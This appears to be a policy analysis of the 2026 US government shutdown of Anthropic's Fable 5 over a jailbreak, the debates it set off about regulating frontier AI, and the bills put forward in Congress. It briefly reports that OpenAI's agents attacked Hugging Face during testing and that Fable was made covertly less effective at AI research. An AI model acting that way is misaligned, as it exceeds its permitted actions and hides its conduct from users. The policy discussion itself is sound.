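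Two weeks later the company published results from its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If the results are right, shutting down Fable did almost nothing to hinder attackers, because they could use other models instead.

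Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making its product available again. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. Helen Toner, who directs a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks and that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe that evaluation in detail.

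The officials had to decide before anyone had run these comparisons, so a short pause while experts checked whether the jailbreak was narrow would have been easy to defend. Keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks is harder to defend, because the most important comparison, trying the same jailbreak on other models, should take days at most.

### Eighteen days

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

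On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

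By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria:

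- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first of these, which suggests that such a scale could have been useful on 12 June.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the withdrawn license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter does not define a breach or provide for a hearing or an appeal, and the exact terms of the commitments are secret.

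OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its newest models only to a small group of approved customers. Everyone else got them about twelve days later, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* by informationmatters. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. Within a month of an order that disclaimed any licensing, two leading developers had waited for the government's consent before releasing a model to the public.

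### Allies without access

The restriction alarmed governments outside the dispute. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. Fortune (2026) found that European businesses were most unsettled that a foreign government could cut off, without warning or appeal, a tool they used every day. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centers to make the administration reconsider.

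The British government spent the weekend after the letter lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source quoted in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* said it had "zero chance". Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee, then called for "a realistic plan to achieve sovereign capabilities in critical areas", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. In August the Cabinet Office told the business department to urgently assess how Britain's economy and security would be affected if people and companies there lost access to frontier models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026).

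AISI, the British institute that had tested Mythos Preview and helped to test Fable's safeguards, also lost early access to a new model, which matters more for Amodei's argument. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI to test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The reason was probably pressure from Washington. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, writes in *Locked in* that the United States had asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI. In October the White House reversed its decision to block British testing, according to newspaper reports relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. AISI later tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release.

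In his essay, Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies that share AI's benefits, defend each other against cyber attacks, and coordinate their safety rules. The letter of 12 June took a cyber defense tool away from those allies. Toner criticized this at the time, saying export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because allies were supposed to be using the models to strengthen their defenses.

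The British think tank's report, published in November, treats another cutoff as a realistic possibility. It says Britain could probably never control an essential part of the AI supply chain alone, and recommends pooling resources with other middle powers until the group has something the United States needs.

### Are existing powers enough?

A reader could conclude from this that Amodei's proposed statute is unnecessary, since the government pulled a frontier model off the market within hours of deciding to, without a new law from Congress. Kessler came close to arguing this at the July hearing. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next developer to cooperate with a voluntary system, Kessler replied that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said he did not think more regulation "equates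 to more national security".

He can point out that in 18 days the administration got a better safeguard and a promise of early access from Anthropic, and OpenAI delayed a general release without receiving a letter. A bill with the same aims could easily have waited that long for its first hearing.

Still, the power is narrower than it looked in June, because export law covers only foreigners' access. The government got a complete shutdown only because Anthropic's software could not check users' nationality. With that check, Anthropic could have kept selling Fable to every American, including any who wanted to attack a hospital. Other developers now have a good reason to add one to their own software. Export controls also do little once a developer has published a model's weights, as Reddie notes, and they barely affect what a company's American staff do with a model before release.

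Export law also does not require anyone to test a model. The government's own testers had examined Fable before its launch, but officials acted on a private company's finding three days after the launch, a delay that could be too long for a biological risk.

On the other reading, the episode shows what happens when a government can block a model but has no rules for doing so. Anthropic took this view on the day of the letter, repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but Amodei had asked for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions two days earlier, before he had this grievance.

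The possibility of favoritism is the most troubling part. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and it left OpenAI's comparable models alone on 12 June. Sacks denied any connection. His denial is supported by an official's statement that a fix for the jailbreak could end the standoff, which is more or less what happened. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the episode to his own decision to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Nobody outside the government can determine whether there was favoritism, because the department published no standard for comparing the two companies. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the department increasingly made major policy through private letters to single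 companies.

Anthropic's framework would have changed the outcome, though not necessarily for the better. Under its strictest option, an agency could act on a danger only if the developer or its official evaluator had found it, so Amazon's finding would not have been enough. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, its customers would have kept access to Fable. If it was wrong, a dangerous model would have stayed online until an evaluator agreed with Amazon, unless the law had a faster process for emergencies.

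The second reading is more convincing, but it supports a somewhat different argument from the essay's. Amodei wants a law soon because government is slow. In June the executive branch acted very quickly, but it had no reliable way to find dangers before release and no duty to explain itself afterwards. A delay in Congress is also a little less alarming if officials can stop some dangerous releases in the meantime, at least when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and has many customers abroad.

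A law could require the government to give reasons for its orders without slowing it down much. When the FAA quickly grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, it still announced the order publicly, named the batteries as the reason, and required every airline with the aircraft to show that the batteries were safe before flying it again.

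## June to September 2026: objections to the argument and Amodei's replies

Some critics thought Amodei had brought the June restrictions on himself. Yann LeCun, who used to run AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* suggested that Anthropic might still benefit, because an industry tired of arbitrary orders could accept a system in which the government approves new models. Anthropic was suspected of wanting such a system in order to hurt its rivals even before the essay was published.

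### Regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is regulation that ends up serving the companies it regulates, for example by keeping out competitors. By March 2026 Sacks had conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, though he still said it wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips (MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

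Industries do sometimes capture their regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A notorious case occurred in aviation, Amodei's model for AI. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it admitted no new major airlines. After Congress ended that system, many new airlines started up, even though the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. So safety rules can coexist with competition if the regulator does not also decide who may enter the market.

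Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, objected to Amodei's essay in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), arguing that only rich companies, not a ten-person start-up, could afford independent testing and complicated compliance. Yao Xu and Guo Borui made a more careful version of the argument in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They pointed out that Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a law requiring it would add little to the company's costs and much more to those of start-ups, universities and open-source projects.

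Amodei answered the charge on 15 August in a long post on X, a site he rarely uses. He was responding to Gavin Baker, an investor, who had said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noticed that Amodei himself did not address it, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

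In the post, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power anyway because the best models need so much computing power. He also thinks fair institutions can counteract this, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. His examples were California's SB 53 and SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt" companies below a certain size, and Anthropic's preference for stricter tests on frontier models than on others.

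This is a good answer in the case of Miller's ten-person start-up and the Fudan authors' universities, which are far below the revenue or research spending at which Anthropic's framework begins to apply. But Amodei takes too much credit, because SB 53 does not completely exempt smaller frontier developers. The legislature also raised the law's revenue threshold to $500 million to satisfy opponents, while Anthropic had suggested about $100 million.

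Companies about to cross the threshold have a better, though limited, objection: the duties would take a larger share of their revenue. Suppose the duties cost $20 million a year (an invented figure). A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it on them. Anthropic, whose sales were running at $65 billion a year by August, would spend 0.03 percent. All the duties would also apply as soon as a company crossed the threshold, which gives a growing company some reason to stay just below it or sell itself to a larger one. A legislature could fix most of this by phasing in the duties.

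Even 4 percent is small compared with the cost of chips and electricity. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature, but it does not regard mandatory testing and disclosure for training runs above $100 million as a meaningful barrier to entry.

Anthropic's own conduct has made the charge more believable. According to Evans (2026), Anthropic wrote in the release notes for Fable that the model would be less effective at helping users develop frontier AI, and that users would not be able to see when this happened. Anthropic presumably had safety reasons, since automated research is one of its four risks, but the users it hindered could include its competitors.

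In August Amodei also supported a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, for an AI regulator like FINRA. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version could probably hire experts faster than a government agency, but the largest developers would find it easier to capture.

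### Open-weight models

Size exemptions do not resolve the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered restrictions. Microsoft organized an open letter defending open weights. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it attracted 235 signatures from companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Sacks and others accused the company of using safety to defend its business, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

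Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He conceded that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would do nothing about terrorists or criminals because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

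The same test can still treat open and closed models very differently. Suppose an open model and a closed one could both help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer of the closed model can block such requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. None of this works on copies of the open model that people have already downloaded. If the test measures the risk that remains with safeguards in place, closed models above a certain level of ability will tend to pass and open ones will tend to fail. That would be the right result if the danger is real, and it would also suit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models.

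Amodei replies that testing should decide the question. He disagrees with the open letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and expects the opposite in biology. But he mentions new training methods that might make open-weight models safer. His position is reasonable, provided that someone other than the developers of closed models decides how much risk is too much before any particular model is tested.

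Amodei's replies to different critics are not fully consistent. In July he told critics worried about security that all sufficiently capable models should be tested. In August he told critics worried about regulatory capture that the laws he supports exempt small companies. A small company with a very capable model would be exempt from Anthropic's June framework but covered by the July rule. Requiring tests based on a model's capability is better for safety, but it removes a small company's exemption just as the company becomes a serious competitor.

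### A "DMV for AI"

Sacks responded to the August post by calling any regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI". DMVs, or Departments of Motor Vehicles, are the state offices that issue driver's licenses, and they are known for long lines. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

The June essay contains some of the best evidence for Sacks. Amodei uses drug regulation as one of his models for regulating AI, but he complains that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and that without reforms AI will "jam or overload" the system with new drugs. He does not explain why an AI regulator would cope any better with companies that release new models every few months.

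Delay would be expensive. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues that every week of delay shortens the few months in which a new model earns good profits, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day review of only one company's model takes up about a sixth of it. If every frontier developer has to wait 30 days, competitors arrive later too, and each company loses much less. Delaying a single developer, as the June order did, is therefore the most damaging kind of delay.

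The comparison with the DMV overstates how many applicants there would be, though. The DMV serves millions of drivers, while frontier developers might submit 30 models a year. If each model occupies a testing team for a month, three teams would be busy 83 percent of the time, and queues would form whenever several models arrived together. Five teams would be busy half the time, and waits would usually be short. The FDA had a similar problem with drugs until 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Approval times for typical new drugs roughly halved over the next decade, although the agency came to depend on the industry for much of its budget.

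Kahn replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and added that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He conceded that California's law has made the quip less true. The restaurants are good evidence that regulation need not destroy competition, but they are less useful for judging the effects of delay, because a restaurant that opens a month late does not lose most of its profits.

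Anthropic's framework would not make developers wait for approval of their models, so Sacks's objection applies mainly to the FAA-style regime in Amodei's essay. By June, the administration had also created its own approval queue. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that frontier models were already subject to a licensing regime in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements.

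Some opponents of licensing agree with Amodei that a statute is needed. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* recalls that its publishers warned against an "FDA for AI" when Kevin Hassett proposed one. It argues that the June order is worse, because an approval process at least follows known rules, and calls on Congress to write a law with clear standards, administered by civilian officials. Its publishers and Amodei still disagree about whether a company should need approval before a release.

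### Would China go free?

Sacks also warned that China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn answered that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labeling data and identifying AI-generated content.

He could have added that since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Chinese developers therefore also have to wait for officials, and Kimi K3 still came close to the American frontier. But the rules don't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally. Officials also check largely for politically forbidden content, which is a poor substitute for testing whether a model can help make a weapon. Sacks is probably right that China has no equivalent of the tests Amodei wants.

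Testing would not necessarily end the United States' lead. A 30-day review delays a model's release but not the research on its successor. If American companies are six months ahead, the review cuts their lead in public products to five months, and the lead stays there as long as reviews take no longer than 30 days. Lost revenue could slow later research somewhat. The government could still use a model during its review, so the delay would probably affect national security less than sales.

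Amodei argues that the United States can stay ahead of China mainly by stopping the sale and smuggling of American chips, because China makes too few of its own to take the lead. Miller replies that export controls led Beijing to spend billions on its own chip industry and created a fiercer competitor. Both could be right, since controls may hold China back for several years and make it stronger afterwards. That would be worthwhile only if the next few years matter as much as Amodei thinks.

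In his July post, Amodei writes that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing them. That is plausible, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while they competed. But China may be reluctant to open its models to inspection by countries that are trying to cut off its chips.

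### Does fear sell shares?

Two days after the essay appeared, Kate Aronoff wrote in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* that Amodei, like every chief executive, wants "to write his own rules". She noted that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion before its sale of shares. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good. The Fudan authors add that investors can put a price on a reputation for managing risk.

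Anthropic talks about danger more than its main rival, OpenAI, does. The Financial Times counted words related to risk, regulation or restrictions in the two companies' public statements in 2026. Such words made up 5 of every 1,000 from Anthropic and Amodei and 0.6 of every 1,000 from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

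It is less clear that this helps to sell shares. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amodei and Altman had both backed away from their earlier warnings about job losses as their share sales approached. That suggests they expected investors to dislike the warnings, but also that they adjust what they say to their audience. A claim that a model can outperform nearly every human hacker is different, because customers can also take it as evidence that the model is good at programming. The suspicion of marketing is therefore stronger for claims about what Anthropic's models can do than for warnings that AI might cause unemployment or escape control.

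A speaker's motive affects how much weight to give the speaker's word, but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of the report if it is safe)

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A company that profits from alarm might announce a danger 95 percent of the time when there is one and 80 percent when there isn't, so its announcement should raise the skeptic's estimate only to about 34 percent. An outside tester might report a danger 90 percent of the time when there is one and 10 percent when there isn't, so its report should raise the estimate to about 79 percent.

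The figures are invented, but they show which parts of Amodei's case the accusation weakens most. His claims about hacking are still fairly credible, because the British government's testers and Epoch AI confirmed much of what Anthropic had announced. There is more reason to discount his claims about biological weapons, which rely much more on the company's own measurements.

Amodei has spent more effort answering a different complaint, that his warnings give AI a bad name. In the June essay he rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing" and wrote that people worry because they correctly perceive real risks. In August he called the public's hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said an advertisement promising to cure cancer would not repair it. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer", he wrote, as reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*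 (Ma, 2026). He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

That is a candid reply to Baker, who wanted him to sound more cheerful, but it doesn't answer Aronoff. No statement by Amodei could prove that he is disinterested. The outside evaluations he proposes would help more, because they would let people judge Anthropic's claims without trusting him.

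### Development or deployment

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for far too little. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, argued that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment, because a model that can deceive or escape its developer may do so before anyone decides whether to release it. Amadori also objected to Amodei's coalition of democracies, arguing that in a race for superintelligence every side has a reason to cut corners on safety, and a losing country has a reason to attack before its rival gains a decisive advantage.

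The July attack on Hugging Face supported Amodei's main point, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn. No law required the pause, and a power to block releases would not have covered it.

Amodei's comparison with drugs also supports Amadori more than Anthropic's framework. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's clearance before it tests a new drug on people, usually years before it can sell the drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the core of this system as mandatory testing linked to a veto over some or all of a company's research and development. If an AI regulator had the same powers, a company might need its approval before starting a very large training run or first using a new model internally.

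Carpenter and Ezell doubt that such a system would suit frontier AI if governments applied it simplistically. Drug regulators can identify the product, know most of the ways it might hurt someone, and can see that a company is developing and testing it. An AI product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of its harms. They also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, which is unlikely to reassure people worried about regulatory capture. One of their points supports Anthropic's framework, which could ban a developer's next models after a violation. Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one, and the same is probably true of AI companies.

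Amodei answers demands for stricter measures by saying that rules should fit the dangers emerging now and that governments should prepare to tighten them quickly. This approach works for a danger that grows in visible stages, as hacking did, but works badly for loss of control if the first unmistakable sign is a disaster. By August he supported slowing the best models under some conditions, which brings him partway toward Amadori's position. Amadori's proposal also has a serious weakness, because it needs governments that distrust each other to agree and some way of catching those that cheat.

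A register of frontier models would be useful whoever is right. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that lawmakers focus too much on which rules they want and too little on the institutions that produce and apply rules. She discusses registering frontier models and autonomous agents. If developers had to register a model before or during training, the government would know the model existed, which a law about releases does not guarantee.

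Hadfield also favors regulatory markets, an option in Amodei's essay. In these markets, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies choose which regulator to hire. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Private regulators could probably update their methods faster than a government agency, but companies could choose the most lenient one, so the scheme depends on the government being willing to revoke licenses.

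Other critics want laws about the harm AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument in 2023 in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They thought talk of future catastrophe distracted people from exploited workers, biased systems and the companies responsible for them. The four risks in Anthropic's framework include none of these harms. The framework would not stop states from legislating about them, and the company has a separate plan for job losses, so a government could address both present harms and future risks. But legislators have limited time, and they trade concessions on one subject for gains on another. When Anthropic published its framework, Congress was negotiating a deal that would override state AI laws in return for online safety legislation, according to TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power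 to block dangerous AI deployments*.

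## June to December 2026: what Congress did

Congress was already working on frontier AI legislation when Amodei's essay appeared. Six days earlier, on 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft of a broad AI law. Obernolte and Senator Mark Warner each introduced a narrower bill in July, and by the autumn Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own proposed text. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

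Few in Washington would have expected otherwise. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* had warned in April 2026 that Congress has a history of getting stuck on technology policy, first on privacy, then social media, and now AI.

### The House discussion draft

Obernolte and Trahan called their 269-page discussion draft the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Members publish discussion drafts to collect comments before they introduce a bill. According to LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she supported the bill because of the hacking abilities Anthropic had announced in Claude Mythos Preview. The draft came out 58 days after that announcement, which is good evidence for Amodei's claim that visible risks were making lawmakers more willing to act.

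The draft required frontier developers to file reports and undergo third-party audits, protected whistleblowers, and allowed fines, according to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. It also gave CAISI, the federal testing body, a statutory basis. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The sponsors wanted "one national standard" so that companies would not face dozens of legal regimes, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

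### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced a 74-page bill that grew out of the draft. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's law. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the day of release, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
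- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also engage an evaluator licensed by the department.

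The bill would fix several weaknesses of the state transparency laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply by following a weak one. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face within three days. The licensed evaluators would examine how a company uses its models internally. They would send their findings to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

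The evaluators would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This is a sensible question, but no one can yet measure the benefits or the risk well. Under this test, a very useful model could also pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful one to fail.

No one has to approve a model before its release, but the Secretary of Commerce can stop one. If the Secretary finds that a model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, on the scale set in California's law (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), the Secretary can suspend its development, its release or its use inside the company. The procedure has two stages:

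1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary can issue it before finishing a technical assessment and, if the danger is too close, without warning the developer first. It lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
2. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with fresh findings each time.

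Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could not review a provisional order on its merits until the Secretary had issued a final one. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for about six weeks before a judge considered its merits, more than twice as long as the June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. Each order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days.

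The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received on 12 June, unless officials gave a different reason, such as Chinese access to the model.

### Where the FRONTIER Act is slow

The bill's power to stop a model would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensed evaluators and would then have to license at least one. After that, the largest developers would have another year to engage an evaluator. If Congress passed the bill in December 2027, the first required evaluation might not begin until mid-2029, a year after Amodei's window for powerful AI ends.

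The bill would prohibit states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. This ban has no delayed start date, so developers might escape California's framework rules up to a year before the federal ones applied. Khan warned of this kind of gap when she criticized OpenAI's blueprint. A court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force, but Congress could remove the doubt by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin. States would keep some role, because their attorneys general could sue developers under the federal law.

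Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. Alder, the invented company whose model could help a biologist make a virus, used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act would not apply to that model, though Anthropic's June framework would.

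Digital Policy Alert, a legislative tracker, listed the bill as introduced and under deliberation in *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026). The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

### Two efforts in the Senate

Senator Warner, a Virginia Democrat, unveiled the Secure AI Act on 21 July. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The White House order of June had only invited developers to share their models.

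Warner's bill has no compute threshold. It covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. A board of experts would develop the tests that determine which models qualify and would keep those tests under review. This avoids the problem with Alder, but a developer might not know whether its model is covered until after training and testing it.

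The NSA could only offer guidance, so a developer could ignore the test results and release the model after 21 days, even if testing was unfinished. The fine for refusing access would start at $100,000 a day, an amount Anthropic was making in sales about every 50 seconds by August. King & Spalding's analysis mentions no override of state AI laws, and the firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

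The House and Senate bills would work better together. The NSA would see a model three weeks before the public did, and the Secretary of Commerce could act on what the NSA found. Together, they would come much closer to what Amodei's essay argues for than either bill does alone.

Another Senate effort had better prospects for a while. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Republican Ted Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were drafting a bill. Her sources called it the only viable option before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". That list is narrower than Amodei's and omits cyber attacks, the danger Amodei considered proven.

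Lawmakers were reacting partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than his colleagues by banning superintelligence and pausing AI development. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection" and to pass legislation before it adjourned.

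The three senators were close to introducing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). If the company was holding out for stronger rules or narrower preemption, that would fit its position in June. But Amodei had complained that Congress was slow, so it is still awkward for him that his own company reportedly helped delay the bill with the best chance of passing.

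### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was last edited on 29 September, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

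Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

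Safety advocates were furious. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) pointed out that evaluators would certify themselves, without a license or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

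| | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Evaluators | Independent and qualified; an agency might rate or assign them | Register and certify themselves | Licensed, for the largest developers |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, an unfit or rushed evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
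| Who decides | An agency, or a court if legislators prefer | A court | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later |
| How long a block lasts | Until the developer fixes the problem | 45 days | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| State laws | Stay unless the federal law is at least as strong | Lose force on disclosure, evaluation, incident reports and suspending models | Lose force on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
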